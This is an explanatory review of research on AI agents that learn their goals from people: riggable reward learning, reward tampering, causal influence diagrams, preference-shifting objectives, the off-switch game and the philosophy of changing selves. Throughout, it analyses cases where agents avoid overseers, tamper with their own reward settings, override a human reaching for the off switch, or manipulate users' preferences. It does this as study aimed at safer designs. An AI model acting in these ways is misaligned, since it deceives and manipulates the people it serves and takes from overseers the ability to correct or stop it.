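Gan and Gan would set the amount of practice by results instead of hours. An organization would periodically plant known errors among sound cases and measure how many its reviewers catch without the automated checker. It would also count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. An agent, or the people who deploy it, could use the same tests to estimate how accurate an overseer still is. But in the numerical example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can show that reviewers are far below a 90 percent detection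 target, but can't reliably detect the skill they lose in a single period.

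## Why learning from a person gives an agent a reason to change that person

An agent that learns its objective from its overseer can gain directly by changing what she tells it, whereas it can let her skill lapse without gaining anything. Suppose an assistant writes reports and asks its user whether she wants them long or short. Short reports are easier to write well, and she always says "short" when she is rushing for a train. If the assistant can choose when to ask, it will score higher by asking then. Its timing determines what it learns, even though it hasn't deceived her or broken its learning rule.

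*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes agents that learn a reward function and maximize it during the same run. Designers usually separate these stages. Combining them lets people correct a faulty reward function when the agent finds a way to exploit it, but it also lets the agent optimize their feedback. In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward if he enters it correctly, which gives the algorithm a reason to tell him the password.

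### Learning a goal and choosing one

A reward-learning process, ρ, is a rule that takes everything the agent has done and observed by the end of a run and assigns a probability to each candidate reward function:

P(R | hₙ, ρ)

Here hₙ is the history of n actions and observations, and R is a reward function that scores complete histories. This definition covers an agent that asks a human, but also one that writes down its own goal and reads it back. Armstrong and colleagues therefore looked for properties that separate learning a goal from choosing one.

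A process is uninfluenceable if the environment already settles which reward function is right, or how likely each one is to be right, and the agent only works out which environment it is in:

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

The sum runs over the possible environments μ. The rule η links environments to reward functions, and ξ is the agent's prior belief about which environment it faces. The agent's actions affect what evidence it sees, but not η or μ.

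A process is unriggable if, at every point in the run, the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the average of the reward functions it will end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can't expect the evidence to move them in a particular direction, but the reverse isn't always true. Ryan Carey, commenting on Stuart Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested an analogy with medical trials. The agent's decision has no effect on the learned reward in any individual case under an uninfluenceable process, but under an unriggable one it may have effects that cancel out on average, like a drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half.

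Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is easier, so it earns the child 10, while medicine earns 1. The learning rule is always the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents:

- If the child knows that the parents agree, and both answers are equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. The right career is already a fact about the family, and either parent can reveal it.
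- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the choice of parent decides the career.
- If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child can pick a career by picking a parent, and asks the mother.

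When the parents' answers are independent, no fact about a family whose parents disagree could determine the right career. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is right, whatever the father would have said, but the same child would have become equally certain about medicine after hearing "doctor" from the father. The right career would therefore have to be both banking and medicine.

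A learning process can look careful and still be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post introducing the paper, describes an AI that must find out whether people prefer cake or death from two guards, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. Suppose the AI's rule is to work out which guard is truthful and, once certain, accept that guard's answer. If it is nearly certain that the truthful guard would say "cake", but death is easier to provide, it does best to walk away before becoming certain or to force the guard to say "death". A cruder rule, asking a guard at random and believing the answer, doesn't have this flaw, but the guard may well be lying. A process that can't be rigged therefore ensures that the AI learns something, but not necessarily what people want.

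### Reversed goals and certain losses

An agent can have a reason to manipulate a learning process even when the process is unriggable, meaning that the agent's influence on what it learns cancels out on average. Armstrong and colleagues give an example from chess. After a coin toss, the agent either plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins, or plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the goals but not the colors. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning, so it makes the swap. Monitoring only how often the agent ends up with each goal would not reveal this.

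Armstrong and colleagues also proved that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same optimal behavior, but the counterpart may need impossible environments and goals that nobody would choose. In the counterpart for the child whose parents answer independently, if both parents would say "banker", the right goal is one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical reward. If they would disagree, it is an equal mixture of the two. After one parent says "banker", averaging over what the other might say gives exactly the banking reward, so the child behaves as before. An agent can therefore be learning about a fixed fact, in this technical sense, while doing something its designers would call cheating.

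With a riggable process, the agent may even choose an action that is worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother now incurs a penalty of 1. If banking is the right goal, asking her yields 9 and asking the father yields 10. If medicine is the right goal, asking her yields 0 and asking him yields 1. Asking the father is better by 1 in both cases. The child still asks the mother, because her answer would make banking the goal and yield 9, while the father's would make medicine the goal and yield 1.

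An agent that does as well as possible under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. Armstrong and colleagues proved that for every riggable process, there is some replacement set of candidate reward functions that, with the same learning rule, makes the best policy give up reward with certainty. Not every riggable agent behaves badly, however. If both careers paid equally and asking incurred no penalty, the child would have no reason to prefer either parent. A riggable rule becomes dangerous when some goals are easier to satisfy than others, which is usually the case.

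### Asking what she would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a repair that makes any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it with a reward function written in an envelope. If the designers tell the agent to maximize the reward function that was put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect which function that is. If they specify whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If they specify the function the envelope would have contained in an hour had they never turned the agent on, the agent can still write a message in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

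In the general version, the designers choose a fixed default policy π, and the agent tries to find out what it would have learned by following π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π, μ) · P(R | hₙ, ρ)

The sum runs over complete histories. The result depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does.

To test the repair, Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a 4-by-3 grid using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method. Money lies one step north of the starting point and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 if the goal is banking, the stethoscope is worth 1 if the goal is medicine, and every step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. If it asks neither, it scores itself on an equal mixture of the two goals. Under the default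 policy, an agent walks straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats her answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
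| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, each answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent takes four extra steps to ask her first, though it already knows her answer, because its rule makes banking the goal only after she answers. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them, since asking either would replace an easy goal with a harder one. It counts the money at half its value, although both parents would say it is worth nothing. When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, though half the time the mother would have given a different answer.

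The mother's answer is correct here only because the experimenters chose a default policy of visiting her. If the default had been to visit the father, the standard agent would have been right to ask him. The refusal to ask doesn't depend on the default, because both parents would have given the same answer.

That refusal is also the result most relevant to an off switch. By Good's theorem, an agent with a fixed goal never expects to do worse by hearing free information. The standard agent does expect to do worse, because the answer would change its goal as well as its beliefs. The agent would avoid an overseer in the parents' position when it expected her to give it a harder goal.

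The repair is difficult for designers, who may have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The repair therefore conflicts with the first criterion of corrigibility, which requires the agent to tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it. If programmers can change the agent's goal, the agent has a reason to influence how they change it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify.

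Even an uninfluenceable learning process may not protect the overseer. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Koen Holtman imagines an agent rewarded for how much its human teacher smiles. The agent's actions cannot change this reward function, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes her smile. Holtman recommends models that represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

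### Tracing incentives through a diagram

A causal influence diagram can make that separation. It represents an agent's situation as a network of variables, with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utility it maximizes and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means one variable can affect another. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

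Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to work out whether an agent would use its decision to control some variable X. Let U(X_d) be the utility that would result if decision d changed X but had no other effect. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

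They proved that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Without such a path, the agent either can't affect X or gains nothing by affecting it. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

A recommender system that chooses posts to maximize clicks may have an incentive to change the user's opinions, because the posts affect her opinions and her opinions affect what she clicks on. A more emotional user's clicks might be easier to predict, for example. The system would also benefit from controlling the opinions she held beforehand, but its choice of posts can't affect those. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of her original preferences, an approach related to path-specific objectives. This removes the incentive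 to change her opinions as long as the model correctly predicts what she would have clicked on originally, though the posts may still change her opinions as a side effect.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the path test to an agent's own reward function. In their example, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the robot's initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. If the robot visits her, she corrects the function, but the robot can also alter the settings itself. What it does depends on its design:

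- A standard agent, which maximizes whatever reward it receives, changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds and collects both.
- An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behavior, avoids the user and gathers rocks.
- An agent that judges its plans in the same way, but plans as if its reward function will never change, neither avoids the user nor touches the settings. It ends up gathering diamonds.
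- An agent that treats the user's true wishes as unknown, and knows that it can trust her corrections, visits her as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of these designs. The agent would treat the user's wishes as unknown, but plan as if nobody will ever change the process by which it learns them. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process and the agent would have no reason to resist. This would ease the conflict between uninfluenceable learning and modification at run time, although the agent would be planning on an assumption that its designers know may be false.

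### θ in an assistance game

In an assistance game, an agent treats its user's wishes as unknown and learns about them from her actions. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew the diagram for one such game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Arrows run from the user's wishes, labeled θ, to her actions and to every reward, but no arrow runs into θ. The agent might benefit from controlling θ, since some wishes are easier to satisfy than others, but the diagram gives it no way to do so.

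In reward modeling, an agent learns a model of the reward from human feedback. The diagram for this setup has a path from the agent's actions through the feedback to the reward, because the feedback depends partly on the agent's earlier actions and the reward depends on the feedback. The agent may therefore have an incentive to influence the feedback.

CIRL is thus uninfluenceable by assumption. As Armstrong explains in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, the agent treats the human's true reward function as part of the environment. Her actions are only evidence about it. The agent has no way to change her preferences in this game, so it doesn't learn to leave them alone.

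The assumption protects θ but not everything else about her. The reward-tampering paper shows that an agent of this type has no reason to influence what the user tells it except to make the information more revealing. Even this could be harmful if the agent interrogated her by force. The result also requires that her input affect only the agent's beliefs. In CIRL, her actions also change the world, so the agent can affect the reward by influencing what she does. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a computer does this by hiding incompatible software versions from its user, although her θ never changes.

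The agent also depends on the designers' model of how θ produces her behavior. It never observes θ or the reward, so it can't learn this from experience. The usual model, which treats her as noisily rational, doesn't describe answers that the agent has corrupted. If the agent pressured her into an answer, it could mistake that answer for an ordinary expression of her wishes.

### Adding an arrow into θ

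The model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, replaces the static θ with one that can change at every step:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The agent's action aₜ now helps determine the human's next θ as well as the next state of the world. In this model, θ covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her beliefs and emotions, so the new arrow can represent persuasion, deception or a change of mood. If the agent's reward depends on the θ she has at the time, its action can affect the reward through θ, which may give it an incentive to change her.

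In a variant of the office-supplies game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not consider, the robot can change the human's preferences, and the gain from doing so can be large. If she values paperclips and staples equally (θ = 0.5), the robot does best by making 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her, because 90 of either item would be worth only 45. If the robot first made her care only about staples, 90 staples would be worth 90, a gain of 40. If she already favored staples, with θ at one sixth, 90 staples would be worth 75, and changing her would gain only 15. The robot therefore gains most by changing people whose tastes are balanced.

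If designers assume that θ is static but the human's preferences can change, the consequences depend on how the agent works. An agent that plans with CIRL's diagram won't try to change θ, because its model contains no way to do so. It may still change her preferences by accident, and would then treat her new behavior as evidence about a θ it assumes she always had. Holtman suspects that such mistaken assumptions could make an agent unsafe or very inefficient, but could not construct a toy example that clearly showed the problem.

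An agent that learns by trial and error from people's reactions can learn to change their preferences, even if its designers never considered that possibility or included it in their model. To earn more reward, the agent has to learn how its environment responds to its actions, including how its users' preferences change. If changing those preferences raises its reward, training will reinforce the behavior that changes them.

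Scoring the agent by the θ she started with would remove the direct path from her new preferences to the reward, but leave the one through her actions. If her new preferences change what she does, and her actions change the world, the agent may gain by making her more willing to work toward her earlier wishes. The diagram can show that incentive, but not whether her earlier or later wishes should count.

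## Which of a person's changing preferences the agent should serve

An agent that serves someone whose preferences change has to put some of those preferences ahead of others. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant must either ignore her earlier instruction or overrule what she wants now.

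The choice is harder if the assistant helped change Alice's mind. Suppose its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content. She now approves of the assistant's influence, though it would have horrified her before.

### Rewards that depend on a state of mind

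The dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which the agent's actions can change the person's θ, makes this choice explicit. In full, it is the tuple

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩

S, Θ, A and T are the world states, reward parameters, actions and transition rule, as before. The last part is a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind θ the person could be in. R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward she assigns to a step when her parameter is θ.

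A DR-MDP has a separate reward at each step for every θ, including states of mind the person isn't in at the time, whereas an ordinary decision process has only one. If no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous. Designers then have to choose an objective, a rule that gives each complete history a single score, and so decide which θs' evaluations count. Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent already knows every reward function and how each action changes θ, so better information about the person would not remove the ambiguity.

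To define influence, they compare the agent's policy with an inaction policy, under which the agent does nothing. The person's θ may still change under inaction, and they call this change its natural evolution. A policy influences her if it makes any sequence of θs more or less likely than it would be under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences her. This covers more than the control incentives in causal influence diagrams, because it includes changes that are only side effects of what the agent is trying to do. The baseline is sometimes hard to specify. For example, a recommender system has to show its users something, so its designers must decide which content counts as doing nothing.

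In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state of mind. His rewards are:

| Bob's state of mind | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he were already a conspiracy theorist, but once influenced, he wants the AI to always show it to him, even if he were to lose interest.

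Suppose the AI adds up Bob's rewards as he feels them at the time. Doing nothing yields 10 each round. Showing him conspiracy theories every round yields −100 in the first round, while he still objects, and 100 in each later round. Doing nothing is better over two rounds, by 20 to 0, but showing him the theories is better over three rounds, by 100 to 30, and over ten rounds, by 800 to 100.

If the AI instead scores every round by Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if he started as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him the material and would draw him back in if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically asking people about their preferences again may not prevent it, because someone in Bob's influenced state would ask to stay there. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related objection that anchoring people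 to their current values may keep them from experiences through which values often change.

Scoring by the starting preferences can also give an agent a reason to change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then come to dislike it. By his original preferences, the best policy is to turn him into a poet and keep him writing. Each round is then worth −10 by his new preferences, even though it is a success by his original ones. The −10 could be any negative number, so this objective places no limit on how unhappy he might become.

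Bob and Derek need different scoring rules. Scoring by the preferences a person has at each moment protects Derek but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring by the person's original preferences protects Bob, if he starts in his natural state, but makes Derek miserable.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a serious fault.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
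|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the person as she is at that step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if there are at least three rounds |
| Final reward | For every step, the person as she is at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one round, because only the converted Bob gives a verdict |
| Initial reward | For every step, the person as she was at the start | Locks in her starting preferences, or makes Derek a poet against his later wishes |
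| Natural-shifts reward | At each step, the person as she would have been if the agent had done nothing | Gives no credit for helping her improve on her natural development, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | At each step, the person as she is, but the agent must leave the natural evolution of θ unchanged | Rules out good influence along with bad, and often leaves only inaction |
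| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, for the next step only | Can still reward harmful influence that works at once, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to choose, and may still lead the agent to move her out of that state |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind she could reach | Often permits only inaction |

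Some of these objectives resemble current practice. A recommender system that learns from clicks is close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual training of language models on human feedback is close to final reward, because people judge a response after reading it. This training also looks myopic if a whole response counts as a single step.

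Real-time reward can even lead an agent to do something the person opposes in every state of mind. In another example from the paper, a person in her natural state scores inaction 5 and influence 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction 25 and influence 20, so in either state she would rather the agent did nothing. Over three rounds, inaction yields 15. Influencing her twice and then stopping yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because she gives everything higher scores once influenced.

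It is difficult to establish that the numbers from her two states of mind share a common scale. A defender of real-time reward would need that common scale to argue that she really is better off when she scores everything higher. People might also exaggerate their scores. If Bob knew that his −100 would not protect him, he might report −1,000 instead. His influenced self could then raise its own score, and neither self would have a reason to stop.

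ParetoUD avoids comparing these numbers. It first keeps only the policies that are unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in its name), which means that every reachable θ considers them at least as good as inaction:

E[sum of R_θ under π] ≥ E[sum of R_θ under inaction], for every θ

From these it selects a policy that no other policy can improve on for one θ without doing worse for another. This sometimes allows the agent to influence the person's preferences. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but the cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying undecided is worst. The agent may therefore encourage either career. Bob's two states of mind disagree about everything the agent could do for him, so it must do nothing.

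Carroll and colleagues also argue that no general objective could be right in every case. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her rewards match Bob's exactly, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "energized" in place of "influenced". Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet an objective that uses only the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike.

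One reply is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as whether the material Bob sees is false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the model being incomplete, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends whose tastes are changing, even without a theory of which preferences count. An AI system might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises, even if no objective is correct.

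### How far ahead the agent plans

An agent's horizon, the number of rounds over which it plans, affects how much it gains from influencing a person. Carroll and colleagues consider real-time reward in a finite, deterministic setting where a person has two possible reward functions. Only a particular action by the agent can switch her from the first to the second, and she can't switch back. They prove that if the agent can achieve a higher average reward per round after influencing her than it ever could without influencing her, then every optimal policy influences her when the horizon is long enough.

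This is because the initial loss is fixed and the total gain grows with every later round. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, since he can switch back, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with doing nothing, converting him loses 110 in the first round and gains 90 in each later round, so the AI is ahead by the third.

A short horizon would remove that incentive, but it can create others. Clickbait raises a user's reward at once but makes her disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers her later rewards. A system that plans one round ahead therefore shows her clickbait, while one that plans further ahead shows her ordinary news, at least until the last round, when there are no later rewards to protect. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may also let a system learn strategies that take time to work, such as getting its users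 addicted.

Influence can be worthwhile at one horizon but not at a longer one. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence loses 10 in each of the first two rounds and then yields 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction yields 1 per round. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 rounds.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but choose the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Its designers then retrain it on the sessions its choices produced. Carroll and colleagues argue that if its predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. Real platforms change constantly and use extra filters, so they may not reach that policy.

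### Two kinds of loyalty in the off-switch game

The choice of objective also affects whether an agent leaves its off switch alone. The calculations here extend the +1/−1 example and don't come from any of the papers. The action is again good with probability 0.8 and the overseer judges perfectly, but the agent can now give up k to make her value the action at +1, whatever she thought of it before.

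| What the agent does | Value by her preferences at payoff | Value by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Influences her, then waits for her verdict | 1 − k | 0.6 − k |
| Waits without influencing her | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Acts at once | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that serves the preferences she will have at payoff will influence her whenever k is less than 0.2. It leaves the off switch alone. She is rational in never pressing it, because she now really wants the action she approves. The agent therefore passes the first test of corrigibility, tolerating shutdown, but violates the ban on manipulation. As with a riggable learning process, it gains by replacing a goal that is hard to satisfy with an easier one.

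The agent's incentive to influence her is strongest for proposals she would probably reject. If the action is good with probability p, honest waiting is worth p, so the agent gains from influencing her whenever k is less than 1 − p. If she has only a 20 percent chance of liking an action, the agent would give up almost 0.8 to change her mind.

If the agent can hear her verdict first, it can save its influence for the cases in which she refuses. It then gives up k only 20 percent of the time, and the expected payoff is

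0.8 + 0.2(1 − k) = 1 − 0.2k

This is better than honest waiting for any k below 1, so the agent will now go to five times as much trouble to influence her. It will accept her approval at once but try to change her mind whenever she objects.

An agent that serves her original preferences has no reason to influence her, because doing so would reduce the payoff from 0.8 to 0.6 even if k were zero. But suppose it asks her once, learns that she values the action at +1, and starts work. She later changes her mind for reasons of her own and reaches for the switch. By her original preferences, going ahead is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent overrides her if it can. Her judgement is still perfect, but the agent's objective doesn't count her new preference.

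Drift gave an agent serving her current preferences a reason to keep asking, but it makes asking less useful to an agent serving her original ones. Suppose this agent is 80 percent confident that she originally wanted the action, and her preference changes sign with probability 0.05 each round. Her verdict matches her original preference with probability 83 percent after four rounds and 79.5 percent after five. After five rounds, then, her verdict is less reliable than the agent's own estimate, and the agent would do better to act without asking.

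The other objectives don't clearly avoid the dilemma. Under natural-shifts reward, the agent respects a change of mind that would have happened anyway, but may ignore one that it caused, even by being honest. Suppose it tells her that the action will delete her photographs, and she objects. She would still have approved without that information, so the agent may go ahead. Under ParetoUD, if she could come to value the action at either +1 or −1, the agent would have to do nothing, even when she asks it to go ahead, because she would prefer shutdown if she valued the action at −1.

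### Weighing earlier and later selves

Philosophers have faced the same choice in asking how people should decide for themselves. Parfit discussed a theory on which a person should act on her present aims without giving special weight to her later ones, which Carroll and colleagues compare to initial reward. He also discussed the theory that she should do what is best for her in the long run, but this leaves open which of her selves decides what is best. Parfit thought it was not practically possible to evaluate a whole life from no particular time, because people always evaluate at some time.

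*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) starts from Pettigrew's own decision about whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew currently values time with friends more than time spent as a parent, but has seen other people's values change when they became parents. Under expected utility theory, a person should choose according to what she believes and values, but the theory gives no rule for choices that will change her values.

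Several of the book's cases show how hard it is to favor one self over the others:

- Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10 percent of his pension payments to charity. He wants to do this now, but expects that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children.
- Cheragh is considering writing a novel that would meet her present standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.
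- Aneri is choosing between a conservation job that suits her present values and a police job that she would find frustrating. If she joined the police, her values would probably change until the job suited her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

Fernando's choice resembles the off-switch dilemma, because signing would stop his later self from cancelling his earlier decision. Cheragh will regret whichever option she chooses, which makes it hard to rely on hindsight in her case.

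Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes this as treating oneself as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. The weights need not be equal, and much of the book discusses how to set them.

In the off-switch example, a weighted average can avoid both faults, but only if the weights lie in a narrow range. Let w be the weight on the overseer's preferences at payoff and 1 − w the weight on her original ones. If the agent influences her, the action always goes ahead and is worth

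w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.6 − k

Honest waiting is worth 0.8 whatever the weights, since her preferences stay the same. The agent therefore gains from influence only if w is greater than 0.5 + 2.5k. If she originally approved but later changed her mind on her own, going ahead is worth (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w, so the agent has no reason to override her if w is at least 0.5. A weight between 0.5 and 0.5 + 2.5k is safe in both cases. If k is 0.04, that range is 0.5 to 0.6. If k is 0, only a weight of exactly 0.5 is safe.

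Even this fails if the agent can make her feel more strongly. If it could make her value the action at 3 instead of 1, then with equal weights influence would be worth 1.8 − k, and the agent would gain from it for any k below 1. A weighted average therefore depends on comparing the strength of different selves' preferences, a problem to which Pettigrew devotes a chapter. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may keep abandoning her earlier plans. They also note that it may be impossible to separate the weight she gives her future self from her present values. For instance, Bob's horror of conspiracy theories already reflects how little he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist.

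The philosopher L. A. Paul has a more basic objection. People can learn what some experiences are like, such as becoming a parent, only by going through them and being changed. A person can't know in advance how much her future self will value the result, so she has no number to put into the average. An AI system might have more to go on, because it could study many people who had already been through the change, but that would help only if she would respond as they did.

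### How the change came about

A weighted average doesn't reflect what caused a preference to change unless the weights depend on the cause. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterward that it left her better off. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggested that she should judge it beneficial both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends this test from single nudges to whole policies, which is also why it permits so little.

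Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* focuses instead on how values change, arguing that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In the off-switch example, an agent that serves the overseer's preferences at the time of payoff may manipulate her, and one that serves her original preferences may keep her from changing her mind. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* applies the same argument to values in society as a whole.

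Ammann illustrates the distinction with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley becomes obsessed after a recommender system supplies a stream of videos. All three end up with the same taste, so the taste itself can't explain why Daniel's change seems acceptable and Elsa's doesn't. Ammann suggests that the difference lies in how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case is unclear by this standard, because nobody forced Finley to watch, but the system may have made it harder to stop and think.

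The standard doesn't settle every case. Antidepressants can change what someone cares about by acting directly on her brain, yet many people would accept this if she consented. Consent may not be enough if she didn't know what the drug would do. Someone might also welcome a change both before and after it happens, even though she couldn't safely stop halfway. Always requiring a way to turn back would rule out some changes that everyone involved would endorse.

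An off switch lets an overseer stop an agent when she notices that it is influencing her, which seems to be the control that Ammann asks for. But in the off-switch example, she can do this only before the influence has worked, because afterward she no longer wants to use the switch. To protect her, the switch has to come with a way of finding out what the agent is doing to her while she still objects.

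In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) question whether an agent can avoid influencing a person's preferences. They review evidence that people often form preferences while being asked about them. People are more likely to favor a medical treatment if they hear its survival rate than if they hear its death rate, even when the two describe the same odds. After making a choice, they tend to value the option they chose more highly, especially if their initial preference was weak. In close cases, asking the overseer for a verdict may therefore help to determine what the overseer wants, whereas the off-switch game assumes that asking only reveals it.

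Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as the problem of guiding how preferences develop. They want preferences to change coherently, with protection against manipulation, and in ways the person could endorse on reflection. They also point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, often with general approval. But a person could be asked to endorse a change either before or after it happens, and Bob would give opposite answers in his two states of mind.

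An agent has to establish that a preference changed before asking whether the change was legitimate. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 participants, who each completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison, and they were less consistent when the choice was harder.

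Participants' answers seemed to change for different reasons. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, while others seemed to vary at random. An agent should probably follow a change caused by reflection and disregard one caused by tiredness, but both can produce the same pair of answers. An overseer who presses the off switch to stop something she approved last week may have reconsidered, or she may have found the decision close both times.

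### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what they want, and these may help an agent decide which changes to allow. Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness and sees joking as a waste of time, but would like to value frivolity a little more. Spending time with his friend Gail would probably change him in this way. Giang wants the change now and would presumably be glad of it afterwards, so an agent that encouraged him to see her would seem to be helping. Bob, in his natural state, would say in advance that he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Asking people which changes they want can therefore distinguish some cases that ParetoUD would treat alike.

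A DR-MDP can express such preferences only indirectly, through the rewards a person gives to the agent's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that reward functions can also evaluate changes from one reward function to another. In the off-switch example, suppose the overseer objects to the agent changing her mind and values such a change at −m. Influencing her is then worth 1 − k − m, so the agent has no reason to do it if m is at least 0.2.

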